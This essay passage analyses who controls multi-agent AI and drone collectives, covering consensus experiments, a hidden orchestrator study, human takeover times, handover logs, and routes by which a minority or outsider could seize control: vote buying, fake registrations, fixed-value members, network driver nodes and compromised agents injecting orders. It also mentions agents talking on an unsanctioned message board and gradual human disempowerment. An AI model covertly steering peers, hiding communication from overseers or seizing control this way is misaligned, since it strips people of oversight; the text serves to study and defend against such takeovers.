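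Whether a group can reach agreement depends on how its members are linked as well as how many there are. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites a proof that the number of liars, *f*, must also be less than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of members whose removal splits the network. A ring of 100 drones has a connectivity of 2, so without signatures it can't tolerate even one liar.

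This is mainly a problem for decentralised control. An honest controller sends everyone the same plan, so members don't have to compare messages. It still has to guard against false reports, but it can outvote *f* sensors that give them if 2*f* + 1 sensors observe the same thing. But the whole arrangement depends on the controller's honesty, and drones that can only talk to the controller can't discover that it gave them different orders.

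### Language-model agents that have to agree on a number

The theorem shows that a method exists but doesn't guarantee that agents will find it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of language-model agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number, and the group had to choose one of these starting numbers. No agent could work out the answer alone, and none had a reason to prefer any particular number.

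In experiments by Berdoz and colleagues, only 41.6% of 600 runs without a faulty agent ended in a valid agreement. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, reached one in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Just warning the Qwen3-14B agents that liars might be present lowered their rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding a single liar to a group of eight honest agents was enough to make agreement collapse. The honest agents rarely settled on a wrong value but usually ran out of time, which is still a failure when a decision is urgent.

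Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. The bound allows up to seven liars in such a group. In one set of ten runs with two liars, the agents agreed only once. Anand and Pappas then added a filter that removes the *f* lowest and *f* highest numbers sent to an agent before the agent sees them. With the filter, the agents agreed in all ten runs.

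The filter kept working with more liars than the bound allows. Anand and Pappas explain that the bound concerns the worst possible liars, whereas theirs pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes them. Their liars, like those of Berdoz and colleagues, also sent the same number to everyone. Neither experiment therefore tested liars who send different numbers to different members, which is the behaviour that makes three members too few. Both experiments used small models, so stronger ones may well agree more often.

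### The claim that language models exceed the bound

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of language-model agents often tolerate more faulty members than the classical bound allows. Groups of seven gave good answers with six "malicious" members, when the bound allows two. The paper attributes this to the agents' scepticism towards wrong messages.

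This does not contradict the theorem, which does not cover tasks that an honest agent can do without any messages. In the generals' problem, an honest agent needs messages because only the sender knows the order. Zheng and colleagues asked questions with a right answer, such as school mathematics problems, and picked ten per task so that the stronger model would usually succeed and the weaker one would often fail. The honest agent ran on the stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, so it could have ignored the other agents and done equally well whether there were six or six hundred of them.

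The six malicious agents weren't lying either. They ran on a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, with the same instructions to be helpful and solve the problem. When every agent was linked to every other, 62.86% of first answers to the mathematics questions were right, an average of 4.4 out of seven. The honest agent can account for at most one of these, so the malicious agents were right at least about 57% of the time.

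Zheng and colleagues then built a method that gives more weight to confident agents. One version asks each agent how confident it is, and the other estimates confidence from the model's internal activity. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested stated confidence in groups of four strong agents, two weak ones and one that lied by claiming a confidence of 1.0 whatever it answered. With all agents linked, the group's answer was right on 43.0% of mathematics problems and 16.7% of common-sense questions, while the strong agents had started at 81% and 85% respectively.

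In Lee and colleagues' own method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself and discards some of those that score below its own. Groups using it were right 80.0% and 83.3% of the time on the same two tests, close to what the strong agents managed alone. The method works because an agent can judge a mathematics answer for itself, so it would not help drone A decide whether the coordinator had really ordered B to return.

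### Networks that survive random failures

Most failures are accidents, and accidents are easier to survive than lies. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, had groups of agents answer a question, read some of each other's answers, revise their own and finally vote. In each round, every agent gave a random answer with probability *p*. If *F*(*p*) is the group's accuracy at that rate of failure, its resilience is

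*R* = (1/*F*(0)) ∫₀¹ *F*(*p*) d*p*,

the average accuracy over all failure rates, as a share of the accuracy without failures. A group with accuracies of 80, 76, 70, 50, 30 and 10% as *p* rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 has a resilience of about 0.68. A group with exactly half that accuracy at every step gets the same score, so resilience has to be read together with accuracy.

Resilience rose with the number of agents and links. Random errors spread across the possible answers, so on a question with ten options, six failed agents give each option an average of 0.6 votes. Four working agents usually outvote them, but would lose to six dishonest agents that agreed on one wrong option.

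Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained a model to propose networks with a fixed number of agents and links, then adjusted each agent's instructions to suit its place in the network. On mathematics problems, groups of ten agents with 20 links scored 0.807, compared with 0.760 for the best rival method. With 20 agents and 60 links, the scores were closer, at 0.853 and 0.846, so careful design seems to matter most in small groups. In the example they show, every agent has the same number of links, while one rival method clustered the links around a single agent.

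In a single case study, a hierarchical network was also more resilient than a centralised one of the same size. In these networks, a link means that one agent reads another's answer, and no agent gives orders. The finding supports spreading these links across agents, but it leaves open who should decide.

### Checking and spare paths

Kim and colleagues found fewer omissions and contradictions in teams whose orchestrator checked the work, but the supervisors in the study of communication faults almost always failed. The two studies tested different failures. Kim and colleagues' orchestrators received messages that contained mistakes, which they could catch by checking, but a supervisor has nothing to check when a message goes missing.

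A spare path, by contrast, does little to prevent silent failures, which give no immediate sign of trouble. In matched runs, the extra link cut the overall failure rate from 94.6% to 32.1%, but the share of runs that failed silently hardly changed, from 17.6% to 16.6%. Most of these silent failures came from evidence that looked normal but was incomplete or altered. In one run, a verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The sequential team that recovered in all 18 runs had both a check that rejected the bad evidence and another way to get the evidence.

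A trusted checker can protect a group even when most of its members lie. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) tested teams of five agents, three of which were instructed to insert subtle errors. A stronger model outside the team scored the team's answers, and each agent gained or lost credibility according to its contribution. A coordinator then weighed the agents' answers by their credibility. For agents on Llama 3.2 arranged in a chain, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 23% to 43%. This doesn't break the bound, because the team relies on a judge and a coordinator that Ebrahimi and colleagues assume are honest.

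That assumption is the weak point of any checking controller. A collective can use three checkers to avoid trusting one, but a lying worker may then send each of them different evidence. If any one of the four, worker or checker, may lie and messages are unsigned, the checkers have to compare what they received before they vote. Each piece of evidence then takes nine messages instead of one.

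## Whether people can tell who is in control and take it back

Checkers and quorums protect a collective without outside intervention. Leaving final control with people requires more, because a person who wants to overrule a controller has to know which member that is and have enough time and attention to do better than it would have.

### A coordinator the team did not know about

Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, compared teams with an open leader to teams with a secret one. Each team had five agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in one of three structures:

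- In the visible structure, everyone knew which agent led, and it shared summaries under its own name at three fixed turns.
- In the hidden structure, the same agent edited and passed on the discussion at those turns, but the other four saw only a notice that team policy had been updated. Their instructions called them equal members.
- In the flat structure, all five were equals and nobody edited anything.

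About half of the teams also received a long list of ethical principles. In 180 of the 365 runs, the agents lived in a shared building whose automated manager made increasingly harsh demands, ending with an order to send one agent into the freezing cold. In the other 185, they reviewed a software specification.

Fukui's main measure, the dissociation index, takes its name from psychiatry but counts only actions and words. It puts three quantities on a common scale, then adds the share of actions that were private notes to the number of protective words and subtracts the number of sexual words. Only the researcher could read the private notes. Among teams with the ethical principles, the hidden structure scored 0.65, the flat one −0.08 and the visible one −0.34. The gap between hidden and visible is about one standard deviation (0.975, with a margin from 0.48 to 1.55). The gap between visible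 and flat could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that an open leader is better than none.

| Role | Private notes, share of actions | Words spoken in public |
|---|---|---|
| Visible leader | 21.5% | 1,433 |
| Worker under a visible leader | 5.4% | 1,238 |
| Hidden coordinator | 43.7% | 981 |
| Worker under a hidden coordinator | 11.2% | 1,143 |
| Member of a flat team | 6.1% | 1,336 |

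The coordinator was told in its instructions that the other members could not directly see its statements, which is enough to explain why it spoke less and wrote more notes. This explanation is simpler than Fukui's interpretation that the coordinator retreated into private thought. The hidden and visible teams differed little in their use of protective and sexual words, so the gap in the index comes mainly from the notes. The coordinator alone accounts for about half of the difference in notes.

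The workers account for the other half, and their figures are harder to explain away. They didn't know about the coordinator, and a keyword search of their messages and notes found no sign that any of them had noticed it. But they received unsigned policy notices, while teams with a visible coordinator got signed summaries. Sending the same notices with no agent behind them would show whether the hidden coordinator or the impersonal notices made the difference.

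Every team that reviewed a specification with planted errors found at least one of the three, so the finished work did not show how the team was organised. The test was too easy to reveal a difference in quality. Its keyword scoring also registered hits in all 60 runs with no planted errors. Fukui lists the keyword measures as the study's most serious weakness, and says he found the coordinator's pattern only after the fact and in a single model.

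These figures describe how one model writes under particular instructions, and they can't predict how human staff would react to a secret manager. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, warn that a pattern familiar from human groups may come from a different process in machines. They describe an experiment in which people repeatedly played a game where each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better by cooperating. People cooperated more with software players than with human ones, but this difference disappeared once they learned what they were playing against. So people's behaviour depends on who they think is acting, but disclosure reduced cooperation in this experiment. The better argument for showing people who is in control is that they can't overrule a coordinator they don't know about.

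### Tracing a result to one member

If nobody recorded who decided what, an investigator might try to work it out from the result. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, found that the answer depends heavily on the method. They built teams in the four arrangements that Kim and colleagues had tested and measured each agent's share of the credit or blame in four ways: removing the agent and rerunning the team, asking a language model to judge what would have happened without it, putting a different model in the same role, and improving the agent's instructions.

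The table shows how evenly the credit was spread on planning tasks in Minecraft. A score of 1 means all agents had equal shares, and 0 means one agent had all the credit. A team of six in which one agent has 70% of the credit and the others have 6% each would score 0.61.

| Method | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
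| Ask a model to imagine its removal | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Replace its model | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Improve its instructions | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

When agents are removed to measure their contributions, the centralised team's work appears to come mostly from one agent, because the team can't run without its orchestrator. When Lu and colleagues replaced the agents' models, contributions were most even in the centralised team and least even in the decentralised one. Both results are correct, because removal shows which agent the team can't do without and replacement shows whose model matters most. Neither test identifies who decided. If six drones receive their orders through one radio relay, removing the relay stops all of them, although the relay decides nothing.

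Asking a model to predict the effect of the removal takes far fewer tokens than a rerun, but its predictions differed from the reruns in 30–52% of the Minecraft cases. Most of the errors were predictions of success where the team failed, and a stronger model did no better.

Redundant members cause a different problem. Suppose a search needs a heat camera and two drones each carry one. Removing either drone changes nothing, so a method that removes one member at a time gives neither any credit. The Shapley value, which averages a member's effect over every possible smaller team, gives each drone half the credit. The two methods ranked agents similarly on most tasks, but they agreed much less on a set of office tasks where two agents had the same role.

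Whether a member of a collective gets credit or blame can depend on how success is measured. In a team of medical agents, Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind the specialist. Diagnostic accuracy fell slightly, while the score on questions of medical ethics rose by 0.06. The original specialist therefore deserves some credit for the diagnoses and some blame for the lower ethics score. An investigator who chooses the method of assigning blame after an accident can influence who gets blamed, so a collective should either agree on a method beforehand or keep a record of its decisions.

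### How long drivers need

The best evidence on taking control back comes from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then ask the driver to resume. Driving researchers call this handover a takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles about it. Response time runs from the request to the driver's first conscious action, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10%.

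In one analysis of 520 cases, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take back control from an automated car, and the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and 550 metres in 19.79 seconds.

The average is a poor guide for designers because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. Nine drivers who need 2 seconds and one who needs 9.2 would also average 2.72 seconds. Experimenters often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, and the tenth driver would not be ready by then. Liang and colleagues report evidence that 7 seconds is too short for most drivers in real conditions, and that drivers given 7 seconds understand the situation poorly. The studies they compare suggest times from 5 to 15 seconds.

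Drivers with little time respond faster, but they tend to overreact and need time after the first action to steady the car. In one study, drivers needed at least 4 more seconds before the hazard to keep collisions down to the level the researchers had set. Across the studies that allow the comparison, the recommended warning time is 6 seconds longer than the average response time.

Warnings can also come too early, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. They hypothesize that results improve and then slowly decline as the warning gets longer, but this curve has not yet been measured. Current prediction methods still fall short for individual drivers, according to *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). *Highly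 automated driving*, a study of collisions during the handover, found that a driver's success depends mainly on working memory, which a car can't easily observe.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports that standards require sufficient warning before a driver takes over but don't specify how long. The drivers in its real-car tests were young, experienced and attentive, so the paper treats their response times as relatively short.

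### One person and many robots

A person supervising robots often has to notice trouble without an alert, unlike a driver, whose one vehicle signals when it needs help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people each watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could step in once per tunnel by giving it a point to drive to. The researchers made the robot get stuck at a known place and counted 10 seconds after that as the right moment to help.

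Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot time to free itself. The groups also chose different points on the map, but this difference was smaller. Only five participants counted as experienced, and the statistical test treats each person's four runs as separate evidence, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Jiang and colleagues conclude that robots should be able to ask for help and people should also be able to step in unasked.

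The number of robots one person can supervise, which researchers call fan-out, varies so much with the task that no general figure exists. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can supervise a swarm of that size. In military field exercises in 2021, a single commander in a virtual-reality headset directed about 100 ground and air robots and completed the missions. Software estimated the commander's workload from body measurements and a model of visual load, and 3.2% of its 12,181 estimates were in the overload range.

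The evidence is encouraging but limited. Only two commanders took part, both trained on the system. They mostly gave orders such as "survey this building" to a central dispatcher, a program that could choose suitable robots nearby and pass on the instructions. The study therefore shows that one person can supervise 100 robots through a central program, but it provides little evidence about swarms without one. The commander's workload also frequently crossed the overload threshold, and an average over whole missions hides when this happened.

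Taking back control seems to be the hard part. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a test in which 18 volunteers directed a robot swarm while instruments recorded their heart rate and skin response. They showed less strain when the robots completed a sequence of tasks alone, and more when a sequence failed and the volunteers had to intervene again.

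Sudden changes in the number of robots add to an operator's workload. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload. After the number of drones fell by two, workload tended to stay higher than if the number had been constant. Jumps of eight or more made people less accurate, and several participants described them as stressful or disorienting. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could spot a missing drone. Still, a handover that gives an operator eight extra drones at once is likely to go worse than one that adds them in pairs.

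*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a review of research on humanlike robots, cites findings that operators can become less aware of the situation when they supervise more robots, and that more automation can make them complacent. It concludes that nobody yet knows how to ensure that people intervene in time across a networked fleet.

### What a record of handovers must contain

It is easier to tell who is in control and take it back when there is a single controller, because people know where to look and where to send the order to stop. When control moves, they have to find the current controller first. If control has passed to one of six drones and an operator needs five seconds to check each, finding the right one takes 17.5 seconds on average. That is longer than the 5 to 15 seconds that studies suggest giving a driver for the whole handover. A display that names the current controller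 cuts the search to one check. Ordering all six drones to stop avoids the search, but it also stops drones that were working properly.

So a collective that reassigns its own control has to record every handover. Liang and colleagues expect legal disputes about crashes to depend heavily on the data recorders in cars, and call for a standard way of interpreting the logs. A collective needs more than a car does, since control can go to any of several members and cover different goals. Martin and Barber's record of who decides, about which goals and for whom, is a good core, but it has no times or reasons. An entry could contain the following:

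| Item | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number and time | Handover 14, 10:32:05 | Puts handovers in order even if the members' clocks differ |
| Who decides, on what and for whom, before and after | Before: the coordinator chooses destinations for drones 1 to 6. After: drone 3 does. | Shows exactly which decisions moved |
| Who started it, and under which rule | Drone 3, after 60 seconds without contact | Separates a permitted handover from a takeover |
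| Times of request, acceptance and first action | 10:32:05, 10:32:07, 10:32:15 | Reveals any gap in which nobody was in control |
| What the new controller received | Drone positions and open tasks, but no map of the school | Shows whether it could have decided well |
| How a person can take control back | Order to drone 3; without contact, the drones hover | Tells the operator what to do now |

The record must also name whoever wrote or edited each message. Fukui's coordinator would not appear in a list of handovers, because control never moved. The coordinator influenced the others through unsigned notices, so naming each notice's author would have exposed it. Even a complete record of official messages omits what members exchange elsewhere, as agents did on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026.

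If only the controller holds the record of changes in control, whoever gains control can leave out how that happened. Copies held by a majority of members, as in Raft, are safer, but a drone that has lost contact can't reach a majority. It must either wait, which defeats the purpose of letting it act alone, or write the entry locally and share it later. In a flood, writing locally is usually better. The operator's display will then sometimes be out of date, so it should show the age of each entry. If the latest entry from drone 3 is four minutes old, the operator should check who is in control before sending an order.

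## How a minority or an outsider could take control

A change of control is a takeover, rather than a handover, if the collective's rules did not give the new controller its control. The old controller's agreement matters less. When the Raft members on one side of a broken cable elect R, the old leader P has no say and does not know about the election, but R's election is still legitimate because every member runs the procedure that produced it. A coordinator who willingly gives a stranger the codes to the drones has agreed to a takeover if the rules did not let the coordinator choose a successor.

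The test becomes harder to apply when the rules allow something that nobody intended. If members may sell their votes, someone who buys a majority gains control without breaking any rule. It can also be unclear who counts as an outsider. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, point out that systems combining living and engineered parts have ambiguous boundaries. For example, xenobots (tiny robots built from living cells) depend on human experimenters, design software and robotic platforms. It is similarly unclear whether a manufacturer that can update every drone's software during a flood is an outsider.

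A minority or an outsider can take control in four main ways. It can collect votes, steadily pull the members' estimates in one direction, occupy the right places in the network, or receive decisions one at a time from people who each have a good reason to hand them over.

### Collecting a quorum

In a collective that decides by vote, whoever controls a quorum controls the decisions. How hard it is to get a quorum depends on how votes are created. The table uses invented prices for a hypothetical collective of 100 members that decides by majority.

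| How the collective gives out votes | What an outsider needs | Price of each vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per member, from a closed list | 51 of the 100 members | €1,000 to win over a member | €51,000 |
| One per member, and members may sell | 51 purchased votes | €3 | €153 |
| One to anyone who registers | 101 new registrations | €0.01 | €1.01 |

Votes can be cheap to buy even when losing control would hurt the sellers. Suppose a takeover would cost each of 100 members €100, and each member thinks their vote has a 1 in 50 chance of deciding the outcome. Keeping the vote is worth only €2 to its owner, so an offer of €3 looks good. The buyer can get a majority of 51 votes for €153, and the members together lose €10,000. They could avoid this by agreeing not to sell, but each would still gain by breaking the agreement.

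In the last row, the outsider adds new votes instead of winning existing ones. Raising the quorum does not help much. With a two-thirds rule, the outsider can outvote 100 honest members with 201 false registrations, which cost only about €2 in total. Groups of software agents are vulnerable to this if every copy of an agent gets a vote, because copying a program costs almost nothing.

A refundable deposit for each vote is a weak barrier to a takeover. Someone who deposits €1,000 for each of 101 votes and withdraws the money after a week loses only the interest, about €97 at 5% a year. The deposit protects the group better if the money stays locked until the effects of the vote are visible, or if the group can confiscate it for misconduct. Either way, only people who can afford the deposit can vote, which may exclude the residents of a flooded district.

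A closed list is the strongest of the three arrangements if its members are independent of each other. If 60 of the 100 run the same flawed software, an outsider can take control by exploiting that flaw instead of winning over 51 members separately. Anyone who can edit the list can take control without winning over any members. In Raft, a change to the list must be accepted by majorities of both the old and the new list.

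An attacker may not need a whole quorum either. If ten members use a quorum of seven, which is designed to cope with up to three liars, four liars can block every decision by staying silent. They can also vote for one plan in front of three honest members and a different plan in front of the other three, so that each group counts seven votes for its own plan. Neither tactic gives the liars full control, but during an emergency either could do as much harm as full control would.

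### A member that never changes its value

In a collective that averages its members' numbers instead of voting, one member can take control by sending out the same number at every step, whatever it receives. If the group is connected, the other members' numbers converge to that number.

In the same line of three drones, with the same step size of 0.3, A now always reports 1, while B and C start at 0 and follow the averaging rule.

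| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

With a safe step size the numbers settle, and they can only settle at 1. Once they stop moving, each follower's number equals the average of its neighbours' numbers. If a follower holds the lowest number in the group, its neighbours must hold that number too, because otherwise their average would be higher. The same applies to their neighbours, and so on along the links to A, which holds 1. The lowest number is therefore 1, and by the same argument so is the highest.

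The size of the group does not change the final value, so one fixed member prevails in a group of 30 as it does in a group of three. The larger group takes longer to reach that value, which gives somebody more time to notice. In a line of 30 with the fixed member at one end, reducing the other members' distance from its value to a tenth takes about 2,700 steps.

A second fixed member with a different number stops the first from bringing the whole group to its own. If five drones stand in a line and the two at the ends hold 1 and 0 forever, the three between them settle at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Engineers can use this effect by having every drone give some weight to its own sensor reading. In the line of three, suppose B and C both measured 0 and treat that measurement as one extra neighbour. They then settle at 0.4 and 0.2 instead of 1, and A's influence weakens with distance. However, the drones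 no longer agree on a number, which was the purpose of averaging. The filter that Anand and Pappas tested, which discards the highest and lowest numbers, keeps agreement possible but needs members with many neighbours, and C has only one.

Neighbours can easily spot a member that never moves by comparing its messages with the rule. A member that drifts slowly, or claims to have a faulty sensor, is much harder to tell from an honest one.

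### Minorities that know where to go

A member that keeps to its direction while others adjust may be hostile, or it may be an animal that knows where the food is. In *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (2005), Couzin, Krause and colleagues modelled moving groups in which only a few animals had such knowledge. The few could guide the rest without signalling, even though the others could not tell which animals, if any, were informed. Larger groups needed a smaller share of informed animals to guide them.

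*Leadership in Moving Human Groups* (Boos, Pritz and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which people moved across a virtual playing field for money, seeing only the movements of players near them. A minority who knew of a particular goal led the uninformed majority to it through movement alone.

This usually benefits the followers, who reach food or money they would have missed. But members who can't tell who is informed also can't tell an informed member from an outsider that moves with the same confidence. The outsider may need to lead only some of the group directly. According to *Coordination during group departures and progressions in the tolerant multi-level society*, which concerns wild baboons, the rest of an animal group typically follows once a critical portion has followed the initiator. If that portion is ten animals out of 30, persuading ten is enough to move all 30.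 Such a threshold also protects the group, because the rest won't follow an initiator that attracts only nine.

Couzin and other colleagues reported in 2011 that uninformed members can also help prevent a minority from taking control. A small faction with a strong preference could impose its choice on a larger faction with a weaker one, but adding members with no preference returned control to the larger faction. This may be because members without a preference copy whatever most of those around them do, which makes a faction's size matter more relative to the strength of its preference.

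The two findings are compatible because they concern different situations. In the 2005 result, the uninformed members have no goal of their own for the minority to override. In the 2011 result, two factions oppose each other and the uninformed members favor the larger one. Uninformed members therefore give little protection against an outsider who meets no opposition. Because they copy the more numerous side, an outsider who can add many false members could also win them over.

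### The right places in the network

An outsider who can send signals to a few members of a group might steer the rest through them. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, asked how few members this takes. In their model, each member has a number, which changes at a rate set by the numbers of the members that link to it and the fixed strength of each link. The outsider has control if it can bring the group from any set of numbers to any other. A member that receives its own signal from the outsider is called a driver.

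The fewest drivers can be found by counting links. A matching is a set of links in which no two start at the same member and no two end at the same member. If *N* is the number of members and *M* is the number of links in the largest possible matching, the outsider needs

max(*N* − *M*, 1)

drivers.

In a chain of five, where each member influences the next, the matching contains all four links. The outsider needs 5 − 4 = 1 driver, the first member. In a star of five, where a hub influences four outer members, all the links start at the hub, so a matching can contain only one of them. The outsider needs 5 − 1 = 4 drivers, the hub and three of the outer members.

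An outsider who controls only the hub cannot fully control the group, because the hub's signal reaches all four outer members at once. If the links have equal strength and everyone starts at 0, the outsider can bring all four outer members to 3, but cannot bring one to −3 and the other three to 3. Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, describe the same restriction in a star of three, where the two outer members always move in a fixed proportion.

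Liu, Slotine and Barabási found that sparse networks with very uneven numbers of links need the most drivers, and that the drivers tend not to be the members with many links. But an outsider would seldom want the full control that this formula measures. To send all the drones away from the school, the outsider only has to push them in the same direction, and controlling the hub is enough to do that. The fixed member in the averaging example also captures the group, though it cannot set each member's number separately.

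The number of members that must be driven also depends on whether a hub can send each member a different signal. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) assigns the changing quantities to the links, so a member can send something different along each one. Liu and Barabási's rule for this model is to drive every member with more outgoing than incoming links (and one member of any separate part of the network where the two are equal for everybody). In the star, only the hub qualifies, so the number falls from four to one. Taking over a hub is therefore much more useful if it can address each member individually, as an orchestrator does, than if it broadcasts one signal to all.

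### The objection from the members' own dynamics

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) object in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* that the original calculation assumes a member's number stays where it is when nobody influences it. Most real things change on their own: animals die, chemicals break down, and a drone pushed off course may return to it. In the formula, this tendency acts as a link from each member to itself. All *N* of these links fit in one matching, so *N* − *M* is 0 and a single signal is enough for any network. The signal has to enter at members from which links lead to everyone else, such as the hub in the star.

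Cowan and colleagues call the result "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks, and they do not conclude that outsiders can easily control everything. They take the result as a reason to doubt this way of counting and would rather ask how close a network is to being uncontrollable.

Liu and Barabási answer that the number of drivers falls to one only if the members differ. If every member has the same dynamics, the outsider needs as many drivers as if they had none. In the star, the outsider needs four drivers if the four outer drones are identical, two if two of them return to course at one speed and two at another, and one if all four speeds differ. A fleet of identical drones is therefore harder to steer in this sense than a mixed one, although identical software lets an outsider who finds one flaw use it against every drone.

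Even where one driver is enough in principle, steering the collective can take more effort than is feasible. Liu and Barabási measure effort as the squared strength of the signal, added up over time. In the direction that is hardest to steer, it grows roughly as exp(*N*/*D*), where *N* is the number of members and *D* the number of drivers. For 20 members, exp(*N*/*D*) is about 485 million with one driver and about 148 with four. These values illustrate the growth and are not forecasts for an actual fleet, but they suggest that a low driver count alone is no cause for alarm.

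The mathematics also assumes that members respond to signals by a fixed rule. Agents that run on language models do not, and their messages can carry instructions. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how one compromised agent can redirect others through the messages that agents forward, summarise and store. The shape of the network, the routing of messages and the sharing of memory affect how fast the problem spreads and how hard it is to contain. The paper's general advice is that a message from one agent should not be able to act as an unchecked order to another. A compromised orchestrator is worse, since the other agents are supposed to follow its orders. They need some limit that does not depend on the orchestrator, such as a person who has to approve certain actions.

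### Control that people hand over themselves

The fourth route requires no break-in or deception. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state through small steps, even if AI capabilities never jump suddenly and AI systems don't coordinate to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues think systems such as the economy and the state serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because the systems depend on people. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work, most people lose the income that makes firms produce for them,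 and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

Competition drives each step in handing decisions to software. Suppose two firms each earn 10 while people decide what to buy and from whom. If one firm delegates these decisions to faster software, it earns 12 and the other falls to 6. If both delegate, each earns 11. Each firm therefore earns more by delegating, whatever the other does, and both end up richer than when people decided. Neither firm's accounts show what the people who used to make these decisions have lost.

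The steps also reinforce one another. Firms that gain from delegation can use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of it. People and firms stop investing in skills they expect software to take over, which makes further delegation more attractive. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two end points. In relative disempowerment, people may be wealthy but no longer direct the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain land, energy and food because AI systems outbid them.

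No single step in this story meets the definition of a takeover. Each delegation follows the rules, and someone with the authority to delegate accepts it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. Such a loss is hard to guard against because there is no intruder to detect and no moment when an alarm should sound.

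People who delegate a decision can keep the authority to reassign control, as the fourth position recommends, but lose the ability to use it. Suppose one trained person can direct ten drones, and a rescue service owns 600. Taking back the whole fleet requires 60 such people. If the service has kept only five because the software has worked well for years, it can take back only 50 drones, or about 8% of the fleet, even though its rules give people the final say over all 600.

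Another reply is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises gradual scenarios, such as that of Kulveit and colleagues, for counting only the feedback that speeds the process up. He argues that they treat technology as the main force and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas history contains many reversals because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He cites the historian Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Jedlička thinks the largest disruption could come from conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI, before it exists.

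Jedlička fairly criticizes how little detail the scenario gives about politics, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer "Not necessarily", because the pressures in the economy, culture and the state spread into one another and weaken the usual means of resistance. Some of the mechanisms Jedlička lists, such as attachment to AI systems and lock-in, could also make delegation harder to reverse. His argument shows that more futures are possible, but not that resistance would succeed.

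Much depends on whether people resist while they still have leverage. Suppose they hold 100 kinds of decision, hand over a tenth of what remains each year, and can reverse course only while they hold at least a third. They have ten years to do so, or three if they hand over three tenths each year. Their leverage might run out because, for example, a strike can stop a firm that depends on its workers but has little effect on one that has replaced them.

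Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process, and that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough. Software that follows a firm's instructions would still take part in the competition between the two firms. Kulveit and colleagues also call for ways to measure how much influence people have lost. A rescue service could start with its record of handovers. An auditor who checked forty entries one by one might find nothing wrong, because each showed a permitted transfer with a sensible reason. The auditor would also have to count how many decisions people still make, and have the staff take some back from time to time to find out whether they can.

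## Cases in which control changed hands without consent

Some losses of control can be traced to the day or even the minute, though slow ones have no date. In 2020 and 2022, people used votes to take over organisations that ran on blockchains, which are shared records kept by many computers. In two cases from 2026, the members of the collectives were AI agents.

### The Steem blockchain, 2020

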